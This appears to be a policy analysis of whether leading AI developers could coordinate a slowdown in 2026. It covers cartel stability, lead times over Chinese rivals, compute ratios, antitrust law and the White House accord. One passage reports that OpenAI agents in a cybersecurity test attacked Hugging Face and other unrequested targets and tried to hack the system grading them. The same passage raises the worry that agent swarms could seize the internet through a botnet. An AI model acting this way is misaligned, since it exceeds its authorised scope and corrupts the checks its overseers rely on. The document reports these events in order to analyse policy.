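The average payoff is highest when all five developers join. But a member that leaves the full group gets 16.5 instead of 12.5, and one that leaves a group of four gets 10.5 instead of 9. A member of a group of three gets 6.5 whether it stays or leaves, so three is the largest group that can last. This limit is the same for any number of developers, because a member of a group of *k* does at least as well by staying only if (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3) is zero or less. A group of three adds 6 units of slowing, compared with 20 under full cooperation.

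Barrett found that a treaty can keep many members when it achieves little more than they would have achieved without it, but keeps few when there is a lot to gain from cooperating. This suggests that a voluntary pause would keep few developers if pausing together would benefit them a lot.

The model leaves out two things that matter for AI. Developers deal with one another repeatedly, so the threat of a renewed race could hold a larger group together. But an outsider that wins the members' customers gains more from staying out than the table shows. A benefit that only members receive could offset the gain from leaving. In this example, a benefit worth 4 to each member would be enough to keep all five in, since 12.5 plus 4 equals the 16.5 that a deserter would get. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules worked this way. For AI developers, the benefit might be government contracts, cheaper insurance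 or access to chips.

### How long a lead lasts

For a pause or a pace limit, the members also need to know how long they can sustain it before an outsider overtakes them. A full pause or a partial slowdown delays the frontier by at most the members' lead, as long as outsiders don't slow down.

Measure speed so that normal progress at the frontier is 1, and measure the lead *L* in months of normal progress. The members slow to speed *s*, while the best outsider moves at speed *v*. Each month the outsider closes the gap by *v* − *s*, so after *t* months the gap is *L* − (*v* − *s*)*t*. It reaches zero after

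*L*/(*v* − *s*) months.

If the outsider moves at normal speed (*v* = 1), a six-month lead allows 12 months at half speed or 6 months of full pause. A one-month lead allows 2 months at half speed or 1 month of full pause.

Twelve months at half speed and a 6-month pause both leave the members 6 months behind where they would have been. As long as the outsider moves at normal speed, the members cannot gain more than *L* months of delay, however they spread it out.

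This changes if the outsider is slower. At a *v* of 0.8, a full pause lasts 7.5 months, while half speed lasts 20 months and delays the frontier by 10 months. If the members slow only to 0.8, the outsider never catches up, so a group with slow rivals can sustain a mild slowdown indefinitely, but not a pause.

### Who is how far behind

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes two ways to measure a lag. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leaders had the follower's present ability. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leaders' present ability. Most published figures are backward-looking and correspond to *L*. A full pause lasts as long as the forward-looking lag, *L*/*v*, because an outsider needs that long to reach the point where the members stopped.

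On broad sets of benchmarks, the best open-weight models trail the frontier by roughly three to five months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, which is close to the four months that Epoch AI found. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days.

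Estimates of China's overall lag are longer. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In April 2026 CAISI, the American partner in the Kimi K3 test, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In November the writer Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

The figures differ partly because they come from different tests. scaling01 estimates that Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. That index gives most of its weight to agents and short coding tasks. On Epoch AI's index, which adjusts for benchmark difficulty, Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The gap is wider in hacking, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* names GLM 5.3 as the best open-weight model.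 In the British and American tests, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target in 41 attempts, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. An agreement to hold back hacking ability would therefore have more time than one that covers AI in general.

Lags within the United States are shorter, so the number of American signatories matters. The table illustrates this with Epoch AI's scores for models on general release on 20 April 2026. It starts with OpenAI, which had the highest score, 157.7, and adds its rivals in order of score. It converts points into months at 15 points a year and assumes that outsiders move at normal speed.

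| Developers that sign | Best outsider | Gap in points | Full pause lasts | Half speed lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Google, 156.6 | 1.1 | 0.9 months | 1.8 months |
| OpenAI and Google | Anthropic, 156.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 months | 2.5 months |
| OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Meta, 155.1 | 2.6 | 2.1 months | 4.2 months |
| All five American developers | Moonshot, 151.6 | 6.1 | 4.9 months | 9.8 months |

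An agreement among three developers allows a pause of about two months, and one that includes all the American developers allows more than twice that. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so the order of the American developers is uncertain, but adding the last of them lengthens the pause by far the most. A group of three can meet Schelling's threshold for coverage and still be unable to pause for a full three months.

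Unreleased models can change these leads a lot. In April, Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos Preview, which scaling01 estimates would have scored about 161. If so, OpenAI and Google would have had no lead without Anthropic, and the five together would have led Moonshot by about seven and a half months. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. That was three points below GPT-6 Astra, one of two models tied for the top score, so Google could still have ended a pause by OpenAI and Anthropic within about two and a half months.

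Projections of future progress give the American group more time. On scaling01's fitted trends, Moonshot would reach Mythos Preview's level about 8.6 months after that model's release, and Z.ai would reach it after 8.8 months. If every American developer had stopped in April, the first Chinese company would have caught up in late December. The error range for Z.ai is from under 7 months to more than 12. The trends also come from a period when American companies kept releasing new models that others could learn from, and a pause would end those releases.

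### When followers depend on leaders

Chinese developers have kept pace partly by learning from American ones, for example through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Amodei wrote in the July statement that distillation lets China build much better models than its supply of chips would otherwise allow. He thinks it can bring the best Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones, but not past them.

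If this is right, followers slow down when leaders do. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one advantage of a purely American slowdown, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse methods to steal. In *America First*, mtslive also thinks it very plausible that slowing American capabilities would slow open models elsewhere.

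The catch-up formula can include this. Suppose an outsider would move at speed *a* on its own work, and copying supplies the rest in proportion to the leaders' speed, so that

*v* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*s*.

When the leaders work at normal speed (*s* = 1), the outsider matches their pace and the gap stays the same. When they slow down, the outsider closes the gap by *v* − *s* = *a*(1 − *s*) months of progress each month and catches up after *L*/(*a*(1 − *s*)) months. If half of the outsider's progress is its own (*a* = 0.5), a six-month lead lasts 24 months at half speed or 12 months in a full pause, twice as long as if all of its progress were its own.

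The formula overstates how well a full pause would work. An outsider can keep distilling models that the members have already released, so it would slow only as it ran out of things to learn from them. Theft is worse, because an outsider that steals a model closes its whole gap with the members at once.

Nobody knows the value of *a*, but the outsider's computing power limits it. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage over China is its lead in compute, about 9 to 1, rather than its few months' lead in research. Other estimates are lower. Wang estimates about 7 to 1, and Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The ratio is higher if it counts only the chips that companies own, because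 this excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Developers in a country split its compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if both have equally capable AI to help them. Research speeds up less than proportionally with compute because much of the work cannot run in parallel. The figures fit a rule of thumb that research speed grows with the square root of compute (√3.5 ≈ 1.9).

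On its own compute, a Chinese lab should move at about 0.53 times American speed. But in scaling01's figures, Moonshot has almost kept pace with OpenAI, with its scores rising 13.8 points a year to OpenAI's 14.3. Copying may explain most of the difference between predicted and actual speed, though smuggled chips and the ease of following a known path probably help. If copying explains all of it, *a* is 0.53, and a six-month lead allows about 23 months at half speed or 11 months of full pause.

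In the same figures, Anthropic has been improving faster than OpenAI, at 18 points a year, or 25 if Mythos Preview is counted. Moonshot has been improving at 0.76 times the 18-point rate, so Anthropic's lead over it would grow if neither slowed down. Which developer is treated as the leader therefore matters about as much as the theory.

### Can America afford to slow down?

Parrack argues that an American lab could pace its frontier research without falling behind a Chinese rival. By pacing he means running that research below its maximum speed, for instance by capping the compute used for it, while continuing to sell and use AI. He estimates that the American lab could match the Chinese lab's speed with about 29 percent of its own compute. It could also go somewhat faster than the Chinese lab and use the remaining compute for safety and security.

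*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap of this kind, limiting research on capabilities to 15 percent of a company's compute from January 2027. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Their sample company uses 64 percent of its compute for such research. By the square-root rule, the cap would slow that company to just under half speed, and with *a* at 0.53, a six-month lead would last about 22 months.

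Parrack adds that a sprint may not be much faster than a steady pace. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026. Slowing down would also give American labs time to protect themselves against spies. He thinks they cannot rely on their lead without that protection.

He also compares the number of AI systems each country could run, assuming America has nine times China's compute. If China put half its compute into research and one American lab matched that amount, America would have (9 − 0.5)/0.5, or 17 times, as much compute left for everything else. If five American labs each matched it separately, the ratio would fall to 13. Duplicate research by rivals reduces America's advantage, which is one reason a concentrated industry could slow down more easily.

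Parrack considers three objections. The first is that China might pool its compute while America could not. Chinese companies owned around a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, when OpenAI used 1.74 million. A single Chinese project with all those chips would face a compute ratio of 1.7 to 1 instead of 3.5 to 1. By the square-root rule, it would move at about three quarters of OpenAI's speed without copying anyone, and would close a six-month lead during a full pause in 8 months instead of 11. But China could not pool all its chips, because it needs some to run its existing services.

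A second objection is that the controls on exporting chips to China might fail while America slows down. Some chips already get past them. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) found that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and the equipment around it, that is roughly a million H100-equivalents, about equal to the known Chinese total. If the 9-to-1 estimate leaves out these chips, the true ratio is between 4 and 5 to 1.

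Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates how the ratio of American to Chinese compute might change. If Washington lets Chinese companies use American compute through American cloud providers, the ratio peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027 and falls to 5 to 1 or 3 to 1 by 2030, depending on how many chips China can make. Under strict enforcement, it would be 12 to 1 in 2027 and either 17 to 1 or 5 to 1 by 2030. If a leading lab's share of its country's compute stayed the same, the square-root rule would put a Chinese lab's own speed in 2030 at about 0.93 with a ratio of 3 to 1 and 0.39 with a ratio of 17 to 1. At 0.93, the leader would lose its lead within a few years even if it slowed only mildly.

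The remaining objection is that America might lose its lead by accident. Suppose the American developers believe they are six months ahead and pause for six months, but a Chinese lab has a hidden model and is only three months behind. The Americans would restart three months behind. If their compute then makes them almost twice as fast, and they copy nothing, they need about six months to catch up.

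Temporarily losing the lead would be tolerable if AI progress is gradual, and perhaps disastrous if it is not. Rhodium Group identifies the pace of progress as the question that divides American policy. Anthropic and many others who favour strict controls think that AI able to build its own successors could give the first country to have it a decisive lead, so America can slow down only if China slows at the same time. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, sees such AI as another step in normal development. If he is right, a temporary loss of the lead would do less harm, but there is also less reason to slow down.

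### Binding the suppliers of compute

If too many developers have to agree, it may be easier to bind their suppliers. Frontier training needs chips, and some steps in making them depend on very few firms. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, lists Nvidia, AMD, Micron, TSMC, Samsung and ASML among the companies behind the most advanced chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. If a supplier like this refuses to serve an outsider, the outsider has no other seller, so the refusal can replace agreement among many developers.

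The main gap is outsiders with their own chip industries. China's chip industry is small for now. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that even under very aggressive assumptions about its output, Huawei will produce 4 percent of Nvidia's total AI computing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. But Rhodium Group's ratio for 2030 ranges from 5 to 1 to 17 to 1 under the same strict enforcement, depending on how far Chinese production expands.

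An agreement on new chips would start to matter quickly. The capacity the industry adds each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If the world's total capacity grows at the same rate, chips installed over the next twelve months will make up 60 percent of it by the end of that period. But the suppliers could not recall the other 40 percent, and that is more than enough to train a frontier model.

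Data centre owners could also enforce a shared standard or pace limit on chips already in use, by refusing to rent them to a developer that ignores it. The five largest owners hold 71 percent of the world's AI compute, but the others have nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, more than three times what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Although much of that compute is in small or distant clusters, which are awkward for training, a refusal by the five would be more likely to raise a developer's costs than to stop it.

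The owners would also give up revenue. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American chips and cloud services already help Chinese models to spread. A voluntary agreement among cloud companies has the same weakness as one among developers, because any company that stays out can take the others' customers. Governments can remove the incentive to stay out by making the rule compulsory. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department barred a practice that had let Chinese developers rent American compute in overseas data centres, according to Rhodium Group.

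Supply controls and a slowdown could reinforce each other. In its paper, Anthropic argues that tighter export controls and action against distillation might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic's aim is to keep democracies ahead, but the same lead would allow a full pause of one to two years, even if outsiders continued at normal speed.

Suppliers can do less about the race among the leaders. A cloud company could help auditors check that a customer such as OpenAI or Anthropic keeps to a limit on research compute, because it can see how many chips the customer has and how heavily it uses them. Google and Meta train on chips that they own, so no cloud company can refuse them compute. Google is also the largest owner of AI compute, rents some of it to Anthropic, and competes with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its rivals would be unlikely to trust it to police them.

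## Does competition law allow concentrated developers to agree?

Courts and regulators are especially wary of agreements between competitors in a concentrated industry, which would include an agreement among AI developers or among the companies that supply their chips. An agreement should be easier to reach when only a few developers hold a large combined market share, but it would also look more like a cartel.

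### Two tests for agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American law of 1890, bans every "contract, combination … or conspiracy" that restrains trade. It covers only agreements, so a developer that decides on its own to slow down does not violate it. Several developers that watch one another and each choose to hold back do not violate it either, because American courts do not treat parallel behaviour alone as an agreement.

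Courts apply one of two tests. Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning a court condemns them without asking what effect they had or why the firms made them. Agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output usually fall into this group. Market shares make no difference here, so two small shops that fix prices break the law just as two large firms do.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs harm to competition against benefits. The plaintiff must first show harm, often with evidence that the firms' market share is large enough to let them raise prices or hold back quality. The firms can respond that the agreement also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible, and the plaintiff can then argue that a less restrictive agreement would have done the same. Market shares matter most at the first step, because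 a group with a tenth of the market can rarely do much harm when customers can go elsewhere.

Under guidelines that the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2000 and withdrew in December 2024, the agencies would normally not challenge a collaboration whose members together had no more than 20 percent of the market. The same applied to a research collaboration if at least three other independent research efforts were close substitutes for it. These "safety zones" did not cover agreements that were illegal per se. Felstead doubts that the limits would have helped frontier developers, and the compute figures support this. Meta and SpaceXAI, the two smallest of the five leading American developers, together used 26 percent of the group's compute at the end of 2025. A research collaboration between two of the five could have qualified, since three would remain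 outside it, but a collaboration among three could not, unless a Chinese or open-weight developer counted as a close substitute.

Legal risk therefore depends partly on how far the members are ahead of outsiders. A larger lead lets them pause for longer before an outsider overtakes them, but it weakens their argument that competition survives the agreement.

### From shared findings to a joint pause

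In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) expects most safety collaboration to survive the rule of reason, including testing one another's models and reporting incidents. The legal risk grows when an exchange reveals prices or release dates. A rival might infer either from access to an unreleased model. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only public ones, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been a reason.

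The most developed plan for a joint pause comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, who proposed "coordinated pausing" in 2023. Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, and holds back related research. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. No developer resumes until the danger has been investigated and adequate safeguards are in place. The table lists Alaga and Schuett's four versions of the scheme with other kinds of agreement.

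| Arrangement | Likely treatment in the US | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports and safety methods, testing public models | Rule of reason | Low |
| Testing unreleased models | Rule of reason | Moderate if it reveals commercial plans |
| Technical safety standard | Rule of reason | Low if it leaves prices and output alone |
| Pause version 1: each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | No agreement to judge | Very low |
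| Pause version 2: developers sign a contract to pause | Possibly illegal per se | High |
| Pause version 3: each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to stop | Unclear | Lower than a direct contract, but considerable |
| Pause version 4: a law requires the pause | Compliance with the law is not a conspiracy | None |
| Minimum price for the safest models, to pay for safety work | Illegal per se | Very high |

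An agreement to limit the pace of development would probably carry much the same legal risk as a contract to pause, because Felstead counts agreements to delay releases or limit capabilities as possible restrictions on output.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that the features that make a pause work also prove that an agreement exists. Members need firm commitments, notice of one another's failures, verification and consequences for cheating, much as successful cartels did. Using an auditor as an intermediary may help, but the cartonboard makers were prosecuted even though they used Fides as one.

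Developers could ask a court to apply the rule of reason, arguing that judges have no experience with such agreements. They would still have to persuade the court that safety counts as a benefit. In a 1978 case, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks the safety argument might do better for AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the developers. But a company's lawyers would have to advise it on this before any court had decided the point.

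An agreement that binds suppliers instead of developers can also violate competition law. If cloud companies agreed among themselves to refuse service to an outsider, lawyers would call it a group boycott, and courts have condemned some boycotts without weighing their effects. A government order to refuse service would remove that risk.

European law starts from a similar ban but has a written exception. An agreement is allowed if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. A pause among all the leading developers would have difficulty meeting the last condition. A separate exemption covers joint research by competitors, but only if their combined market share is no more than 25 percent, and it does not protect agreements that simply limit output. Law360's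 *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, from September 2026, suggests that European enforcers see competition as one way to reduce AI risk. The EU can instead impose safety duties by law, as it has done with the AI Act.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026 four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that this makes a subscription worth less. They do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

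The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies on public statements and press reports. The complaint treats Amodei's essay of 12 September as an offer and the other companies' public support for it as acceptance. It also cites a remark by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses and does not claim that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

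No ruling had appeared by early December 2026. The plaintiffs may find it hardest to show what the companies promised one another, because executives can welcome the same proposal without committing to anything. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a complaint against telephone companies because it described parallel behaviour without enough facts to suggest an agreement. Lehane's remark helps the plaintiffs because it points to direct contact between the companies, although several weeks of work on safety tests could be lawful.

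If the court treats the alleged agreement as illegal per se, the plaintiffs won't need to prove market shares. Under the rule of reason, shares would matter, and the four defendants used about 84 percent of the compute of the five leading American developers at the end of 2025. Meta's refusal to slow down would help the defence, since customers would still have a large American alternative, but it would also make the slowdown less effective.

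The plaintiffs want an injunction and treble damages, which are three times the loss they prove. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 million subscribers paid $240 a year and a court found that a slowdown had cut the value of their subscriptions by 5 percent. The loss would be $600 million and the award $1.8 billion, or about ten days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. For companies of this size, an injunction that ended the slowdown might matter more. But plaintiffs can collect the whole award from any one defendant, and that defendant cannot make the others pay their share. The smallest member of an agreement therefore takes on the most risk for its size.

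### A waiver or clearer rules

Amodei foresaw the legal problem and suggested in his essay that the government mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them by issuing a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. His position is sound for agreements on safety tests and technical standards, which carry little legal risk, but an agreement to limit the pace of development would be much riskier.

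A waiver from the Department of Justice and the FTC would not fully protect the companies either, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue, as the four subscribers did. Only Congress could fully protect them, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which goes far beyond a waiver for conversations.

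The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. But he had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines in 2024, so he may be more open to guidance than to an exemption. The two agencies asked for comments on replacing the guidelines in February 2026, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) shows that they were still working on the replacement in July.

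Clearer rules might make an exemption unnecessary. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked contributors in November whether cooperation on AI safety fits within existing antitrust law or needs clearer guidance from regulators. In September, the lawyer Evan Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. One route is to ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which the department states how it would probably respond to a specific plan.

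Guidance may help least with the agreements that carry the most legal risk. In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC who is sympathetic to AI companies, recommends protecting joint safety testing and standards but not bare agreements on output. Many lawyers would call a pause such an agreement. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees the rule of reason for joint research and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it also excludes restrictions on output. Felstead proposes amending the Act to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.

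### Entrenchment and cover for a cartel

Critics fear that a slowdown would protect the companies that proposed it. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports the worry that the leaders could consolidate their power just as others are trying to catch up. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

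This objection is weakest against agreements that developers could make on their own, because a voluntary pause among the leaders should help their rivals catch up, as Cedar did. The objection is stronger if the limit also binds smaller developers, because the limit could then fix everyone's rank, as the Washington Naval Treaty did for navies. The leaders could also use a slowdown to win customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts capability research from 64 to 15 percent of its compute. It could put the freed 49 percent into safety, or into cheaper and faster service that a small rival could not match.

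An exemption could also protect an ordinary cartel. Developers that regularly compare their research plans and release dates would have much of the information they need to coordinate prices, and fewer people could sue them for doing so.

Supporters of coordination can answer with three safeguards. First, a government could supervise the talks, keep prices off the agenda and end the arrangement if it went wrong. This requires a willing government, and President Trump rejected the calls for regulation in September. Second, the exemption could be narrow, with independent administrators handling confidential data, which would make price-fixing harder without weakening a pause. Third, any developer could be allowed to join on the same published terms. This would prevent the leaders from shutting out newcomers, but it would not help a newcomer overtake them, and if everyone joined, no outside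 competitor would be left to constrain the group.

These safeguards seem strong enough for information sharing and technical standards. But a pause limits competition even when nobody abuses it, so allowing one is justified only if the danger is large. A legislature is better placed than the developers to judge whether it is.

### How legal risk changes the forecast

If the law rules out an explicit pause, developers can still hold back while watching one another. The evidence on tacit collusion suggests that this works mainly between two firms of similar size, so the number of leading developers and their relative sizes would be the most useful measures. If a government permits or requires an explicit agreement, members can use inspectors and penalties to keep a larger group in compliance. The number of developers then matters less, and coverage and lead time matter more.

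Competition law makes the Herfindahl index (HHI) harder to interpret. Under the rule of reason, a high HHI may mean that a deal is easier to negotiate but also easier to attack in court. If a pause is illegal per se, it is illegal at any HHI. For a pause or a pace limit, whether a government has authorised the agreement is therefore probably a better predictor than any measure of concentration. For safety tests and information sharing, the law is a much smaller obstacle, and the developers' own incentives matter more.

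## What happened when AI developers tried to agree in 2026?

In 2026 the leading American AI developers tried to agree on a shared standard, consisting of safety teams and outside audits, and on a common limit on pace. By early December they had accepted the standard but not the limit. Nearly the same companies, with much the same shares of compute, made both attempts within a few months, so the two outcomes together test the concentration measures better than either would alone.

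### A summer of warnings

In June Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report warning that AI systems might design and train their own successors within two years, a process called recursive self-improvement. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes the report as a call for the major laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause. According to Scientific American, Anthropic planned to spend the following months asking governments, researchers and rival companies whether a coordinated slowdown could work. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, was skeptical of the warning and wrote that the big companies were all jumping on a "hype train".

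The US government also took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June and then restricted OpenAI's, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026), an industry newsletter. So the companies already knew that Washington could stop a release.

*Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,171 employees signed in July, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, so that pacing would be an option. It did not ask anyone to slow down. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI. Meta later rejected a common slowdown, so the signatures did not reliably predict what the employers would do.

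Also in July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei wrote that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. Anthropic and other companies had similar but less severe incidents.

### Amodei's three steps

The Hugging Face attack was one of two reasons Amodei gave for *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which he published on 12 September. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The other reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer. Amodei had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He thought current models were worth studying, and that an extra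 year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

The essay proposed three steps, each needing agreement from more parties than the last. First, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. One company can do this alone, and Anthropic committed to it at once. Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. Amodei expected some of this to need government support for legal reasons. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

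Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. This ranking is close to one by depth, since each agreement would require its members to give up more than the one before.

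### Nine hours of agreement

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of three rival developers endorsed the essay within nine hours of its publication at 10 a.m. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after it came out, although he had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and he said in an interview released the same day that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

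The four developers accounted for about 84 percent of the compute used by the five leading American developers at the end of 2025. Their public support alone was not enough to start a slowdown that week, because they had not named a limit, a starting date or a penalty. The clearest commitment was to give evaluators access, which Altman called a "great idea" that OpenAI would copy. Anthropic gave six staff of the evaluation group METR employee-like access in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed in November with agreements with four evaluation groups, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

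David Sacks, a former Trump official, quickly challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Sacks and other critics also argued that a slowdown would let China catch up. Amodei had partly conceded this in the essay, writing that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. He based his estimate of how far a slowdown could go on that lead and did not take market concentration into account.

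Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier. Six days after the essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over the alleged slowdown.

### Meta's case against a common pace

On 16 September, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected a coordinated slowdown. In a post quoted by ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he wrote that each developer already has a duty, and good reason, to go no faster than safe training allows. Kitson (2026), in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, reports his view that people won't use agents that don't do what they ask, so developers have an incentive to build safe ones. He also argued that companies face legal liability for harm, and said that Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months to make it safer without asking others to do the same.

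Ten days later Zuckerberg repeated that a company with safety concerns could pause on its own, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) places his position closer to that of Huang, who had said AI companies should "run as fast as they can".

The market argument works best for failures that customers notice. Customers would soon stop buying an agent that emptied their bank accounts. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test and had no customers. Liability may cover some of this gap. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). However, a lawsuit comes after the harm,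 and no court could collect damages large enough to make up for a catastrophe. Amodei thinks safety needs regulation as well as liability, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a critical commentary.

Zuckerberg did accept one kind of restraint, writing that committing "the significant majority of compute" to serving people was among the best ways to develop AI safely. If Meta kept to that, it would spend well under half of its compute on research. Larsen and Dean also propose capping research compute. Zuckerberg and the advocates of pacing were therefore close on what to limit, but they disagreed about whether companies should promise one another to limit it.

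### The White House accord

The Trump administration wanted safety measures that did not slow anyone down. It did not want to lose its edge over China, and the president had pushed back against calls for a slowdown. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms the administration offered the companies: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

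On 29 September, President Trump hosted the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI at the White House and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which all six companies signed. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies' commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

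Two months later, on 3 December, the White House announced the first deadlines. The six companies were to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

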